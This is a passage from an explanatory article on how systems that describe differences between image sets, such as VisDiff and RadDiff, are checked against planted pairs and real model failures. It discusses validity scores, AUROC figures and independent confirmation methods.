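RadDiff's results on pneumonia patients have the same problem. The X-rays of patients who died in hospital showed more tubes and catheters than those of survivors. Doctors use more of these devices on sicker patients, so the devices are probably a sign of severe illness and not a cause of death. The finding could still be useful to someone examining a model that predicts survival, because a model that relies on the tubes might underestimate the risk for a very ill patient who hasn't received them yet.

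In a text example, women's descriptions of happy moments mention children or family more often than men's, with a validity of 0.08. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that family matters more to women's happiness. Women might mention people of all kinds more often.

### Checking a reported difference

Without a planted answer, researchers need a second method to check what a system reports. They have used quite different ones:

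| Reported difference | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ResNets do worse on images with people | A person detector sorts the images | Accuracy is 2.5 to 3.6 points lower with people |
| Stable Diffusion 2 adds frames or borders | An edge detector looks for long, straight white lines | Found in 13.6% of its images and 5.4% of version 1's |
| Stable Diffusion 2 uses more vibrant colours | Average colour saturation | 97.96 for version 2 and 93.49 for version 1 |
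| ImageNetV2 has more photos from Instagram | Upload dates | 2012 to 2014, while ImageNet's images date from 2010 or earlier |
| Memorable photographs show people, close-ups and humour | CLIP matches each photograph to the nearest description | 89.8% sorted correctly into memorable and forgettable |
| Pedestrians in Singapore are more often near construction | Dataset annotations and public statistics | Supported |

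The person detector comes closest to a test of a failure mode, because it measures the model's accuracy directly and doesn't depend on CLIP. But it tests whether a person is present, which doesn't quite match either of the top two descriptions. "Humanized object items" may not involve a person at all, and "people interacting with objects" is narrower. Dunlap and colleagues also don't report the sample size. With fewer than about 2,300 images of each kind, ResNet-50's gap of 2.7 points would be within two standard errors of zero.

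VisDiff found the differences in Stable Diffusion images using one collection of prompts, and the researchers then measured them on images from 10,000 prompts in another. This tested whether the differences had looked large only by chance, in which case they would have shrunk on the second collection. The AUROC values hardly changed, ranging from 0.64 to 0.72 on the first collection and from 0.66 to 0.71 on the second.

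The edge detector's result corresponds to a validity of 0.08, the same as in the invented fog example. The related description about artworks in frames had an AUROC of 0.66 on the same prompts, which would mean a validity of 0.32 for a perfect yes/no detector. The two results can differ because the edge detector counts only white lines of a certain length and thickness, while CLIP's score may also respond to wooden frames or to pictures that look like artworks. Both results support a difference in the same direction, but its size is uncertain.

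The saturation figures are also less decisive than they look. The gap in saturation is about 5 per cent on the new prompts and only 2 per cent on the original ones (112.61 against 110.45), yet the AUROC for "vibrant colors" was slightly higher on the original prompts. CLIP may be reacting more to contrast or the choice of colours than to saturation.

The upload dates confirm that ImageNetV2's photographs are newer, but they don't show that any came from Instagram. A more specific finding, about the class "horizontal bar", has better support. VisDiff reported more men's gymnastics events in ImageNetV2, and when the researchers looked through the images, they found photographs of the 2012 Olympic high bar event, which ImageNet can't include because its images are older. Checking the pictures mattered because this was one of the more notable results from 1,000 separate class comparisons, and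 in that many comparisons some differences will look large by chance.

Truetsch and colleagues compared only one district in each city, Queenstown in Singapore and Seaport in Boston. Construction is also temporary, so a difference found in older recordings may no longer hold when a company's cars arrive. Because the comparison used no data on errors, it doesn't show that the cars detect construction workers badly, but it gives the company a reason to test how well they do.

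The weakest kind of check is agreement with earlier research. Dunlap and colleagues also used VisDiff to compare ResNet-50 with CLIP, which can classify an image by choosing the label whose text is most similar to it. Set A contained the images that only CLIP classified correctly, from the 100 classes where its lead was largest. The top descriptions included "brands and specific product labeling" and "people interacting with objects". On ImageNetV2, the top description was "Interaction between humans and objects".

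The researchers say that the result about brands fits earlier work on CLIP's sensitivity to text in images. In that work, however, text caused CLIP to misclassify an apple with the word "iPod" on it as an iPod, whereas here text seems to help it. Sensitivity to text is compatible with both outcomes, so the earlier work would have supported the opposite finding just as well. Covering the writing and seeing whether CLIP's advantage shrinks would be a more direct test. Tobacco shops would be a good class to start with, because CLIP gets 96 per cent of them right and ResNet-50 only 50 per cent, and the top description for that class was about signs on buildings.

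The ranker's own score can't replace a separate check. For the 13 confirmed differences in OpenD5, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.71 between the ranker's validity estimates and human ones. They call the ranker's estimates informative but unreliable.

A developer who can collect new inputs can do better by gathering some that fit the description and running the model on them. In the fog example, 20 new pictures would be enough, because the classifier should get about 18 wrong, compared with only about 2 if fog made no difference. Confirming ResNet-50's weakness on pictures of people would take thousands. A rare but severe failure mode is therefore hard to find but easy to confirm, while a common but slight one takes a large sample to find or confirm.

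### The case for planted pairs

A planted pair is easier than most real comparisons in nearly every respect, so a low score is informative. If a system can't tell yoga from meditation when almost all of the pictures show one or the other, it is unlikely to find a property that occurs in 8 per cent of a model's errors. VisDiff scored only one point on 57 chest X-ray pairs, which is a good reason not to use the unmodified system on hospital data. However, a system may correctly describe a visible difference and get no credit because the reference description names something else, so it is worth reading some of a low-scoring system's answers before rejecting it.

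Planted pairs also make designs easier to compare. Shen and colleagues tried eight successive versions on the same 57 pairs and found that a medical ranker helped a great deal, while a medical prompt hardly changed the first answer. With the pneumonia patients, they could only have asked experts whether each version's descriptions were true and useful, and they would not have known what it had missed. But the benchmark is too small to reliably detect small improvements, such as the one-point gain in the total for first answers from the last addition, a step that zooms in on parts of the image.

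The systems developed on planted pairs have also found real differences that other methods confirmed, including weak ones such as the white borders. Some real differences are strong. Dunlap and colleagues took the most memorable and least memorable quarters of a photograph collection and had VisDiff write 25 descriptions for each. Assigning each photograph to the group with the nearest description classified 89.8 per cent correctly. If the two groups were equally large, that rule has a validity of about 0.8, close to that of a planted pair. Leaving out the middle half of the photographs helped. A developer could similarly compare a model's most confident errors with its most confident correct answers, though this might miss failure modes that make the model hesitant.

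But confirmed findings don't give a success rate, because researchers choose which results to publish and check, and nobody knows how many real differences the systems missed. For the ResNet errors, Dunlap and colleagues list five top descriptions but report checking only one idea from them, the presence of people.

### Whether success carries over

The best evidence would come from running several systems on both planted pairs and real failures, then checking whether the systems that do better on one also do better on the other. None of the recent work on VisDiff's successors described here reports such a test. Shen and colleagues apply RadDiff to both planted pairs and real groups of patients, but they judge the results on real patients by whether they agree with known clinical patterns. Truetsch and colleagues follow their benchmark with only one comparison on real data.

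Bisht and colleagues tested CCDiff on the widest range of data, including MetaShift and MIMIC-CXR's chest X-rays, but their abstract gives no figure for how well results on one collection predict results on another. MetaShift's labelled differences concern what the images show, so a developer couldn't tell from success on MetaShift whether CCDiff can find the inputs on which a classifier fails.

Kempf and colleagues came closer with text by training an unwanted behaviour into a language model and then looking for it in the model's replies. The same approach could work for image classifiers. Researchers could remove all pictures of dogs in snow from a training set, train a classifier on the rest and measure how often it fails on dogs in snow. They would then know p, e₁ and e, and could calculate the validity of the failure mode before running any system. They could also set the validity to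 0.03 or 0.08 by changing the number of snow pictures in the test data, and find out which systems still name the problem.

Such a study would need more systems than researchers usually compare. Dunlap and colleagues tested six combinations of proposer and ranker on VisDiffBench. With six, the rank correlation between planted and real results would have to be at least 0.89 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. A missing group of training pictures is also only one source of failure, and researchers would have chosen the group because they could describe it. For failure modes that nobody planted, researchers would still have to collect new inputs for each reported description and measure the model's error rate on those inputs.
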